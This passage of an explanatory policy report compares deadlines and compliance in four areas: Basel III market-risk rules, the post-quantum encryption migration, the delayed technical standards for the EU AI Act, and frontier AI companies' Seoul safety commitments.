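Banks lobbied against both packages, so their resistance alone cannot account for the gap. Their lobbying was more successful the second time, probably because in 2010 governments had just rescued banks with public money and few politicians wanted to defend them. What remains would raise capital requirements modestly on average, with Mok (2026), in *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*, reporting an estimated rise of 1.8 per cent for the largest banks. But the first American proposal would have raised requirements for American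 banks by many times that, partly because regulators added rules of their own, and this gave the banks much more to oppose than the Basel text did.

Most likely, fading memories of the crisis made resistance in the United States more effective, and the American delay then held up trading rules in Europe. If the EU and the United Kingdom keep to January 2027, nine more jurisdictions will have market risk rules in force. Based on the September 2025 count, that would bring the total to 19 of 27, or about 70 per cent, four years after the revised deadline. However, the Commission's proposed relief could soften the EU's version until 2029.

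## The move to quantum-resistant encryption

Bank regulators chose the Basel III deadline themselves and could postpone it. Organisations replacing their encryption have to finish before somebody builds a quantum computer large enough to break it, and nobody knows when that will be. The official deadlines are guesses at a safe date, and in 2026 one government and several companies decided their earlier guesses were too late.

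### What a quantum computer would break

When a browser connects to a bank's website, public-key cryptography serves two purposes. Key establishment, or key exchange, lets the two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can tap, and they use that key to encrypt the data they then exchange. A digital signature proves that the website belongs to the bank. This proof relies on a certificate, in which a company that browsers trust vouches for the website's public key. Signatures also prove that a software update is genuine.

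Chen (2026), a mathematician at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, each depend on a hard mathematical problem. For RSA, the problem is finding the two large prime numbers whose product is a given number, and for elliptic-curve cryptography it is a related problem called the discrete logarithm.

Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could solve both the factoring and discrete logarithm problems. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. For example, dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, which then repeat, so the pattern has a length of four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side are 48 and 50. The largest number that divides both 48 and 15 is 3, and the largest that divides both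 50 and 15 is 5, so 15 = 3 × 5. RSA uses numbers of about 600 digits, for which the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a large quantum computer could find it.

The ciphers that encrypt the conversation itself are much less vulnerable. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST believes the ciphers it has approved are strong enough to keep, so only the public-key part needs replacing.

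An eavesdropper who records a connection today gets both the encrypted conversation and the exchange that set up its key. With a quantum computer, the eavesdropper could work out the key years later and read everything. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications, says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose. The owner of the data can do nothing about copies that someone else already holds. Digital signatures do not have this problem, because nobody can forge one until such a computer exists.

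### Eight years to a standard

NIST asked cryptographers for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024, which took much longer than the three years ISO normally allows. By the usual account, NIST received more than 80 submissions, and cryptographers spent most of the time trying to break one another's designs.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | NIST calls for candidate algorithms |
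| 2022 | NIST chooses the first algorithms to standardise |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures |
| November 2024 | NIST publishes a draft plan for retiring the old methods |
| March 2025 | NIST reports on a fourth round and, by the usual account, picks a backup for ML-KEM |
| October 2026 | NIST publishes the final plan |

The dates from November 2024 to March 2025 match the publication list on NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page. Under the final plan, NIST will deprecate the old methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Organisations may keep using a deprecated method if they assess and accept the risk (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026).

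According to MeriTalk, NIST found that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years to go from a standard to full use, because vendors have to build the new encryption into products and customers have to buy and install them. At that pace, a move counted from August 2024 would finish between 2034 and 2044.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the planning problem as an inequality. An organisation is too late if

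*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years it needs to migrate, and *z* is the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. The organisation sends its last message under the old encryption after *y* years, and that message must stay secret for another *x*. If the computer arrives before then, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still matters.

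This example assumes that the present is the start of 2027 and that the quantum computer arrives at the start of 2036. According to Cloudflare (2026), a company that relays traffic for many websites, forecasts made before 2026 typically put its arrival in 2035 or later. The other figures are invented.

| | Card numbers at an online shop | Records at a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Years the data must stay secret (*x*) | 3 | 25 |
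| Years needed to migrate (*y*) | 4 | 8 |
| *x* + *y* | 7 | 33 |
| Years until the threat arrives (*z*) | 9 | 9 |
| Result | Safe, with two years to spare | Missed |

The hospital should have finished migrating by the start of 2011, five years before NIST asked for candidates. It still benefits from migrating quickly, because the records it sends afterwards will be safe. On these numbers, the shop can take its time. But if the quantum computer arrives at the start of 2030, *z* is 3 and the shop will finish four years too late, even though nothing about the shop has changed.

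Since *z* is a guess, it makes more sense to assign probabilities to its possible values. If the computer has a one-in-ten chance of arriving within seven years, the shop's plan has a one-in-ten chance of failing. A government might find that risk unacceptable for its own secrets, and so plan for a much earlier date than the one it thinks most likely.

For signatures, *x* is usually zero, so an organisation only has to finish the move before the quantum computer arrives. But some equipment checks updates with a key that nobody can change after it leaves the factory. For that equipment, *x* is its remaining working life, which can be 15 years for a satellite. The NSA therefore tells agencies to prioritise the signatures on firmware, the software built into a device, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

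### Dates in the US, the UK and the EU

An American executive order of 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) sets binding dates for the most important federal systems. *UK post-quantum cryptography*, a comparison by the British trade association techUK, gives the British and European dates.

| | First step | Priority systems | Remaining systems | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agencies plan in 2026 | Key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | 2035 | Binding on federal agencies |
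| United Kingdom | Organisations find what needs replacing and plan by 2028 | 2031 | 2035 | Advisory |
| European Union | Member states begin by the end of 2026 | High-risk uses in critical infrastructure by 2030 | Medium-risk uses by 2035 | Advice to member states |

The deadlines are close together but require different things. A British company that has a plan in 2028 is on schedule even if it has not yet replaced any encryption. The American order is stricter, but it applies directly only to federal agencies. It also tells regulators to propose a rule that would require certain federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030. The law firm Skadden (2026) expects contractors to pass the requirement on to their suppliers.

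Mosca's inequality shows how much these deadlines would protect. An agency that meets the American deadline on the last day will have sent messages under the old key establishment until the end of 2030. If a quantum computer that can break it arrives at the end of 2035, the last of those messages will be safe only if they need to stay secret for no more than five years. Many government secrets and medical records need protection for much longer, so agencies holding them need to switch well before the deadline.

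### Why the dates moved in 2026

In March 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its three dates for migration in *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*. Google announced in March 2026 that it would migrate by 2029. It had not officially named a date before, according to The Quantum Insider's *Google Shortens Timeline for Quantum-Safe Encryption Transition* (2026). The following month, Cloudflare brought its own target forward to 2029.

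The American order followed in June. A 2022 memorandum had aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, and the order set dates four to five years earlier for priority systems, as FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* explains. Britain did not change its dates. In December 2026 the NCSC called for urgent action but still asked organisations to complete their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031.

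The technical reason for the move was a fall in the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break current encryption. Physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make errors, so it takes several of them to make one reliable "logical" qubit. A widely cited 2019 estimate put the number of physical qubits needed to break a standard RSA key at 20 million.

| Published | Source of the estimate | Key broken | Physical qubits |
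|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Craig Gidney, Google | RSA, 2,048 bits | Under 1,000,000 |
| March 2026 | Google | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | Under 500,000 |
| March 2026 | Oratomic | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | About 10,000 |
| September 2026 | IonQ | Elliptic curve, 256 bits | 19,397 |

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives Google's March figure, and Cloudflare reports Oratomic's. Heffernan's *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (2026), which also promotes one firm's encryption software, gives the estimates from Gidney and IonQ.

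Oratomic's figure is so low because it is for a machine built from neutral atoms, which can be moved around so that any two can interact. Oratomic calculated that such a machine would need only three or four physical qubits for each logical one. Superconducting quantum computers typically need about a thousand, according to Cloudflare. Nobody has built a neutral-atom machine of the necessary size. Heffernan gives 98 and 120 qubits for two of the leading computers in service, so even the lowest estimate in the table would require a machine about 80 times larger.

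Cloudflare believes that the two March results prompted Google's move. Google had announced its date several days before either result was public, though it presumably knew about its own. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* gives more general reasons, including better hardware, better error correction and lower estimates. The results' link to the American order is weaker still, since the order cites no particular result. FedScoop points out that the 2035 goal was set before there were any standards to migrate to. The government might have set earlier dates anyway.

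### Key exchange and signatures in use

In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) tried three times over eight months to connect from 11 places around the world to a million popular web domains, and recorded which methods each domain chose. Their percentages cover the 684,494 domains that connected every time using TLS 1.3, the version of the web's security protocol that quantum-resistant key exchange needs.

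| Measurement round | Domains using quantum-resistant key exchange | Domains using quantum-resistant signatures |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 31% | 0 |
| November 2025 | 47% | 0 |
| March 2026 | 49% | 0 |

About 75,000 more domains refused TLS 1.3, and counting them as non-adopters lowers the March figure from 49 to 44 per cent. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) independently supports the figure of zero for signatures, as it also found no quantum-resistant algorithms in the certificates it examined.

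The share of traffic is higher than the share of domains. According to the figures Cloudflare usually gives, quantum-resistant key exchange protected about 2 per cent of the traffic from human visitors to its network in early 2024, over a third a year later, about half by autumn 2025 and over 65 per cent in April 2026. Cloudflare had turned on the protection for all its websites in 2022, so the rise mostly reflects browsers adding support.

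Cloudflare's figures cover only part of the route between a visitor's browser and a website. The browser often connects to a company such as Cloudflare, which then fetches the page from the owner's own machine, the origin server. A connection can therefore count as protected in Cloudflare's figures while the same data travels between Cloudflare and the origin server under the old encryption. Haque, Vinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Post-Quantum Cryptography Adoption Status in TLS*, tested 10,000 internet addresses for each of seven protocols and found support for quantum-resistant encryption on 9.1 per cent of origin servers for web pages. For email and most other uses, support was below 1 per cent.

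### Who has to act

A browser starts a connection by listing the key exchange methods it supports, and the server picks one. If a browser maker adds a new method and a network company accepts it, every connection between them can use it from then on. Older browsers and servers keep using the old method, so nothing breaks. Users and website owners don't need to do anything. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that the change increased connection time by a median of zero milliseconds.

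Nearly 94 per cent of the domains that had adopted the new key exchange appeared to leave their encryption settings to a hosting or network company. Cloudflare and another network company, Fastly, together accounted for almost 70 per cent. These companies are an unusually helpful chokepoint because they carried out most of the adoption themselves, without having to pressure anyone.

Replacing signatures requires many more organisations to act. Certificate companies have to issue new certificates, often using specialised hardware that their suppliers must upgrade first. Browser makers have to decide which certificates to trust, and website owners have to install them. The new signatures are also larger. Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, lists a signature size of 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, compared with 384 bytes for a common RSA signature, and warns of problems where bandwidth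 is limited, as in satellite navigation.

Adding a new signature method gives little protection while browsers still accept the old one, because an attacker can forge an old signature. Website owners can't drop the old method until nearly all their visitors have browsers that support the new one. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) describes a proposed certificate that carries both kinds of signature during the changeover. Cloudflare expects the whole process to take years and plans to offer the new signatures to visitors in mid-2027.

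Organisations also had less reason to hurry with signatures. Cloudflare notes that deploying them while the threat seemed distant added effort and no value. New key exchange, by contrast, protected data from the day it was switched on. This probably explains some of the gap, but comparing domains by who appeared to manage their settings helps test whether the number of actors matters too. Over 75 per cent of domains that appeared to be managed by a provider supported the new key exchange, compared with less than 10 per cent of those that appeared to be managed by their owners. Both groups faced the same threat and had the same technology, so the difference must lie in who had to act, or in how capable they were.

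Quantum-resistant signatures should then spread fastest where one company controls both ends. An early sign is that Google is building ML-DSA into Android 17, whose software it writes.

### Choosing a date that nobody knows

National deadlines had little visible influence on websites by March 2026. In countries aiming for 2030 or 2031, an average of 32 per cent of domains used the new key exchange, compared with 46 per cent in countries with later targets. The gap disappears among domains hosted by Cloudflare, where adoption was about 94 per cent in both groups, so it mostly reflects differences in how widely each country's websites use companies like Cloudflare. The measurements came before the American order, and the deadlines were years away, so it is too early to conclude that deadlines have no effect.

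The common standard had a much clearer influence. Every domain that used quantum-resistant key exchange by default used the same combination of ML-KEM and an older elliptic-curve method. A few companies had picked this option, which worked everywhere, and the rest of the web got it from them. Governments had not agreed on the combination. France and Germany also listed other algorithms, while the United States and Australia preferred a stronger version of ML-KEM and did not recommend combinations.

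A shared date matters more for the slower parts of the work, where a hospital waits for its software supplier and the supplier waits for a chip maker. Each can plan around 2030 even if it expects the threat in 2040. The date can be useful without being an accurate forecast, but it must be early enough. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that 2031 was "way too late" because adversaries are already collecting data. Agencies may struggle to meet even that date. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* cites an October 2026 report by congressional auditors, which found that agencies had not adequately prepared and had, for example, not fully identified their vulnerable systems.

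People often compare the task to fixing the Year 2000 bug, an analogy that EFF, a digital rights group, calls imperfect. Programmers in 1999 knew when the bug would take effect, and everyone could see whether it had. An intelligence agency with a working quantum computer would have good reason to hide it. Public forecasts may also get worse as the date approaches. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson warned at the end of 2025 that researchers would at some point stop publishing detailed estimates. Google withheld the improved algorithm behind its March result and published only a mathematical proof that it had one. Forecasts of when AI systems will reach a dangerous level of ability have a similar weakness.

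Migrating to quantum-resistant encryption too late can expose secrets permanently, while the main drawback of migrating early is spending money sooner. This favours early deadlines, unless early migration has its own dangers.

### The risk of fixing on weak algorithms

The main danger is that the new algorithms may turn out to be weaker than the old ones. RSA has survived scrutiny since the 1970s, while its replacements have had much less. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* recalls that two Belgian researchers with an ordinary computer took 62 minutes to break SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering in 2022. An organisation that had hurried to replace its encryption with SIKE would have made its data easier for attackers to read.

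Researchers broke SIKE before it became a standard, and the eight years of testing were meant to catch such weaknesses. But confidence in a standard can also weaken after publication. On 30 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found a new quantum approach to some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic said it was somewhat less confident in that mathematics over the long run, according to the Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*.

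The attack is nowhere near practical. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, who helped assess it, told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall well short of what it needs (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). He is not neutral, since IBM developed the algorithms behind both standards, but the NCSC reached the same conclusion.

The cryptographer Daniele Micciancio pointed out that organisations that stopped the transition would be left with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Organisations can also avoid relying entirely on the new algorithms by using a hybrid, which derives the secret key from an old method and a new one together, so that an attacker has to break both. By most accounts, Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid containing SIKE in 2019, and its elliptic-curve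 half would have kept those connections safe from ordinary computers when SIKE was broken.

A hybrid of ML-KEM and elliptic-curve key exchange won't protect an organisation if someone finds a practical quantum attack on ML-KEM, because the same quantum computer will also break the elliptic-curve half. The organisation would then be as exposed as if it had never migrated. The case for moving early is therefore very strong for key exchange, where almost every adopter already uses a hybrid and software updates can replace a weak algorithm.

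The objection has more force for hardware, since a chip with a fixed signature method may stay in use for 15 years. The usual advice is "crypto-agility", the ability to swap algorithms quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this as the real measure of readiness. The NSA asks buyers to choose equipment with enough spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must be quantum-resistant. The government will therefore be buying long-lived hardware built around ML-DSA within weeks of Anthropic's disclosure about the algorithm's mathematics.

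## Technical standards for the EU AI Act

The European Union set binding dates in its AI Act before the supporting technical standards were ready, whereas the United States had encryption standards ready before it set binding dates for using them. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, but committees still had to write the standards that explain how to fulfil them. Six days before the duties were due to begin, an amending law postponed them, largely because the standards were late.

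High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement as examples of where companies and governments use them.

### How the law uses standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms. For instance, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Lawmakers left it to harmonised standards to specify what level is appropriate for software that ranks job applicants, and how a company should measure accuracy.

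The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process by sending a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. If they accept, a committee drafts the standards and the national bodies comment and vote. CEN and CENELEC then publish the result. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard against the Act before citing the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

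Citation gives the standard its legal effect. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that companies following a cited standard get a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume these companies meet the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence that they do not.

Companies can also comply with the Act by other means. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Euronews (2025) that the standards "are not mandatory" and that companies could develop high-risk systems without them. But a company selling hiring software would then have to persuade an inspector that its own accuracy test was good enough, and an inspector in another country might disagree.

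### The request and its deadlines

In May 2023, while the Act was still a proposal, the Commission requested standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system complies). The deadline was April 2025, which allowed 23 months, well below the World Bank's 3.2-year average for safety standards.

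| Date of the plan | Standards due |
|---|---|
| May 2023, first request | April 2025 |
| Schedule in use by April 2025 | August 2025 |
| June 2025, second request | August 2025 or August 2026 |
| October 2025, decision of the standards bodies | End of 2026 |

CEN and CENELEC reported "significant delays" to the Commission in September 2024. The following April they told Euronews (2025) that work on the standards would continue into 2026.

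Sources give different deadlines for the second request. A copy of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) gives 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the decision, yet the Commission also asks for progress reports every three months. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the drafting committee's secretariat, gives August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the request remains valid until February 2027, but it would have left companies no time to apply the standards before their duties began.

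### Why the committee was late

Hennessy and Mügge report in *European standardization in flux* that more than 1,000 experts take part in the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the AI standards, making it the two bodies' largest technical committee. But many had never drafted a standard before, according to the secretariat's slides. The committee was short of experienced drafters, whose help the newcomers needed.

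The secretariat also said that the standards were complex, had no precedent and needed consensus among companies, researchers, consumer groups and others. Consensus is especially hard to reach on fundamental rights, because the disagreements are partly about values.

A standard on bias in hiring software has to define fairness, and more testing will not settle which definition to use. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold. If the software shortlists everyone with the certificate, it selects a larger share of the men than of the women. If it shortlists 40 of each instead, it rejects ten men who have the certificate and accepts ten women who don't. Either result is fair by one definition and unfair by another. The certificate itself may also be easier for men to obtain.

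Hennessy and Mügge argue that how much bias to accept is an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. Roberts and Ziosi add that discrimination laws vary between countries and may not cover every harmful bias, such as stereotyping. A committee therefore cannot simply copy its definition of fairness from the law.

The Act also changed while the committee was working. The Commission's 2023 request referred to the proposed Act, and lawmakers agreed the final text a year later. The Commission updated its request to match the final text almost eleven months after the Act entered into force.

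Existing international standards saved less time than their number might suggest. As of November 2025, ISO and IEC had published or were developing 82 AI standards, which CEN and CENELEC can adopt with or without changes. Hennessy and Mügge found that only about 20 of these overlapped with the European programme. The Commission's request also allowed an international standard to be used only if it was compatible with the Act's definitions and aims.

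The usual explanation for the mismatch is that ISO's risk management standards concern risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act concerns harm to other people. A recruitment firm could manage the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity well and still reject good applicants unfairly. ICC, which represents business, wants European standards to be identical to international ones wherever possible, so companies do not face two sets of similar requirements. Adopting the international texts would probably have been faster, but the Commission could not have cited those that left out what the law requires.

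Commission officials tried to prevent late rejections by following the drafting "much more than usual", in the words of a Commission statement that Hennessy and Mügge quote. Committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had intervened when drafts departed from the Act. This evidence comes from a few off-the-record interviews, so it is hard to say how often officials intervened or whether doing so slowed the work.

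### The shortcuts of October 2025

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to finish the standards by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two of them. A small group of experts already active in the committee would complete six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that passed the enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and the public comment, could skip the final vote.

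The drafting group gives a few people more control over the text, and the committee's balance was already in dispute. According to Hennessy and Mügge, civil society groups alleged that the process lacked transparency and that large technology companies had captured it. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, says that a complainant questioned the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts at a meeting in January 2025. The smaller group could make the problems with transparency and balance worse.

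CEN-CENELEC responded to such concerns that the working groups would still see and comment on each draft before the enquiry, which would remain open to everyone. This is a real safeguard, but people who comment on a nearly finished text usually have less influence than those who write it.

Skipping the vote carries a different risk. ISO allows this only if the enquiry leads to no technical changes, but the European measure lets the committee publish the draft and leave any comments for the next version. Suppose a reviewer points out during the enquiry that an accuracy test misses errors affecting older applicants. The committee could publish the standard with that test anyway, and once the Commission had cited the standard, companies using it would have a presumption of conformity until the revision. The Commission can refuse to cite a faulty standard, but that would undo the time saved.

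### One citation by October 2026

The first standard to reach the Official Journal was EN 18286, on quality management. It sets out how a company should organise the development of an AI system, including how to assign responsibilities, keep documents and monitor the system after sale. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a formal approval vote on it that closed on 11 June 2026, so the committee apparently did not use the shortcut here. CEN-CENELEC published the standard in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the Commission cited it on 14 October.

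The standard took just over three years from request to publication, close to the average the World Bank reports. So it was about 15 months late mostly because the original deadline was too short. It was cited three months later.

EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas, although CEN-CENELEC announced that it "changes everything". A company that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's requirements for quality management, but must still find its own way to show that its software is accurate enough or that its training data are suitable. EN 18286 deals with procedures, for which many industries already have standards. This may be why the committee finished it before the standards on more contested subjects.

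Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, lists 18 standards published by the committee and 35 under development. These totals overstate progress on the Act, because the published documents include a report on environmental sustainability and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. In November 2025, Hennessy and Mügge counted 31 projects that the committee intended as harmonised standards. EN 18286 appears to be the only one that the Commission had cited by mid-October 2026.

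### The Omnibus postponement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the AI Act's dates to allow for the late standards. According to the Council of the EU (2026), the European Parliament approved it on 16 June and national governments on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
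|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

If CEN-CENELEC publishes the remaining standards at the end of 2026 and the Commission again needs three months to cite them, companies will have about eight months to apply them before December 2027. Another eight-month delay would leave companies almost no time to do so, which is the problem the Omnibus was meant to solve.

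By most accounts, the Commission had proposed a movable date in November 2025. The duties would have begun six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the governments dropped the movable date and made those latest dates fixed. A movable date guarantees companies time to prepare, but it also gives any company on the committee a reason to slow the drafting. With a fixed date, a company gains nothing from slow drafting unless lawmakers postpone it again.

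Supporters of the postponement can point out that no standard had been cited when the duties were due to begin. Companies would have had to devise their own methods and perhaps replace them a year later. In the Omnibus, the European Union also attributes the postponement to countries' delays in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act and the system for approving those who check compliance. Even with standards available, some companies might have had nobody to certify their systems.

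One argument against the postponement is that the standards are voluntary, so the duties could have applied without them, as Regnier's answer implied, with lenient enforcement at first. The Commission could also write "common specifications", detailed rules that give the same presumption, but these were late too. The postponement also makes job applicants wait another 16 months for protection, and companies that prepared for 2026 paid for compliance earlier than competitors who did nothing.

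The delay will weaken some protections for much longer than 16 months. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design, private employers could still buy it in 2030 even if it doesn't meet the high-risk requirements. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from its first sale. How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their products and what regulators count as a significant change.

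It is harder to establish whether anyone delayed on purpose. The standards bodies reported serious delays more than a year before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the difficulty of the work explains much of the delay. But several dozen large European companies asked for a pause in the summer of 2025. According to press reports, the Commission firmly refused, then proposed a postponement four months later. A company deciding how much to spend on meeting the 2027 deadline now has good reason to expect that the EU might move it again.

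On balance, some postponement was reasonable by July 2026, because neither the standards nor the authorities were ready. It is less clear that the EU had to postpone every high-risk duty together. The quality management duty will begin only in December 2027, almost 14 months after the Commission cited the standard for it. The EU could have started that duty earlier, although a quality system has to include risk management, and the standard for that was still missing.

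### A code of practice in nine months

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission used a code of practice to explain how developers could comply. ICC described the code as a bridge until formal standards exist.

By the usual account, the Commission's AI Office began the work in September 2024 and invited comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. Thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote three drafts and published the final version on 10 July 2025. This was ten weeks after the Act's deadline but three weeks before the rules applied.

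The experts worked faster partly because they did not need national standards bodies to agree. They read the comments and decided what to change, so an objector could not delay the text by withholding agreement. This gave the experts a lot of discretion, and campaign groups complained that model developers had better access to them than others did.

The Code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Developers can rely on it to show how they comply, but the Omnibus confirms that it does not give a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a binding legal act.

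The Code also gave up detail. Under its chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most capable models, each developer is expected to write its own safety framework, set its own limits on acceptable risk and test its models against them. Two companies could therefore follow the Code while accepting quite different levels of risk. A full technical standard would ideally give them a common test, though in 2025 there was little agreement on what it should be.

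The drafters also narrowed the Code's subject. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess, but the third draft made assessing it optional. The four risks that the final version singles out are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code therefore largely avoided the kind of question about fairness that standards committees find difficult. The nine months it took to write are a poor guide to how quickly the same people could have written the high-risk standards.

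More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers were not among the first signatories. Companies that did not sign still have to obey the Act if they offer models in the EU, but they must show compliance in some other way. Signing carried little risk at first, because the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026.

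Roberts and Ziosi would make this division of labour permanent, with formal standards bodies handling well-established problems and newer, more agile institutions writing technical specifications for the most advanced systems. That suits a field where tests can become obsolete within months, but it could leave the most capable models under the weakest kind of text. The Commission's 2025 request covers only high-risk systems, so it did not start work on the formal standards that are supposed to replace the Code.

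## Safety commitments by frontier AI companies

AI companies had begun to write their own safety plans before the EU published its Code of Practice. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen developers had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral (France), Samsung (South Korea), G42 (United Arab Emirates) and Zhipu (China). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. This gave them less than nine months, half the time that ports had to comply with the security code.

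A safety framework is a company's plan for handling dangerous abilities in its models. It describes the abilities that would require extra protection, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, and the steps the company will take if tests find them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

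### What the companies promised in Seoul

The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight points. Companies must assess a model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how they chose those thresholds. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a company cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

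Other points are much easier to satisfy. Companies must explain how outsiders help to judge their models and frameworks, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved. Companies can withhold commercially sensitive details from the public, although they should share more with governments. They can also change their approach if they publish their reasons.

The commitments specify what each company's framework must cover but leave most of the content to the company. A comparable MARPOL rule would have required every tanker owner to set a limit on oil discharges but let each owner choose the limit. The commitments also do not assign anyone to check the frameworks.

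### Who had published by the deadline

Magic, Minimax, Nvidia and 01.AI also joined after Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates the addition of new names to 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline, so it may be unfair to judge these four by that deadline.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from about that time, names eleven companies with a published framework. By most accounts, around half of these frameworks did not appear until February 2025, and xAI's was still a draft. The table compares that list with METR's December 2025 count.

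| Companies | Total | Published around the deadline | Published by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Later signatories | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |

The late rush resembles the one before the ship security code took effect. Most of the ships that missed that deadline had their certificates within three months, because inspectors were checking for them. In the ten months after the Paris summit, however, only one more AI company, Nvidia, published a framework. Companies that had missed the date faced some criticism but no other consequences.

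Six of the first sixteen companies had no framework at the deadline: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as the promised document. Mistral was still missing from METR's count in December 2025. The company had signed the EU's Code of Practice, but by most accounts the Code does not always require developers to publish their frameworks.

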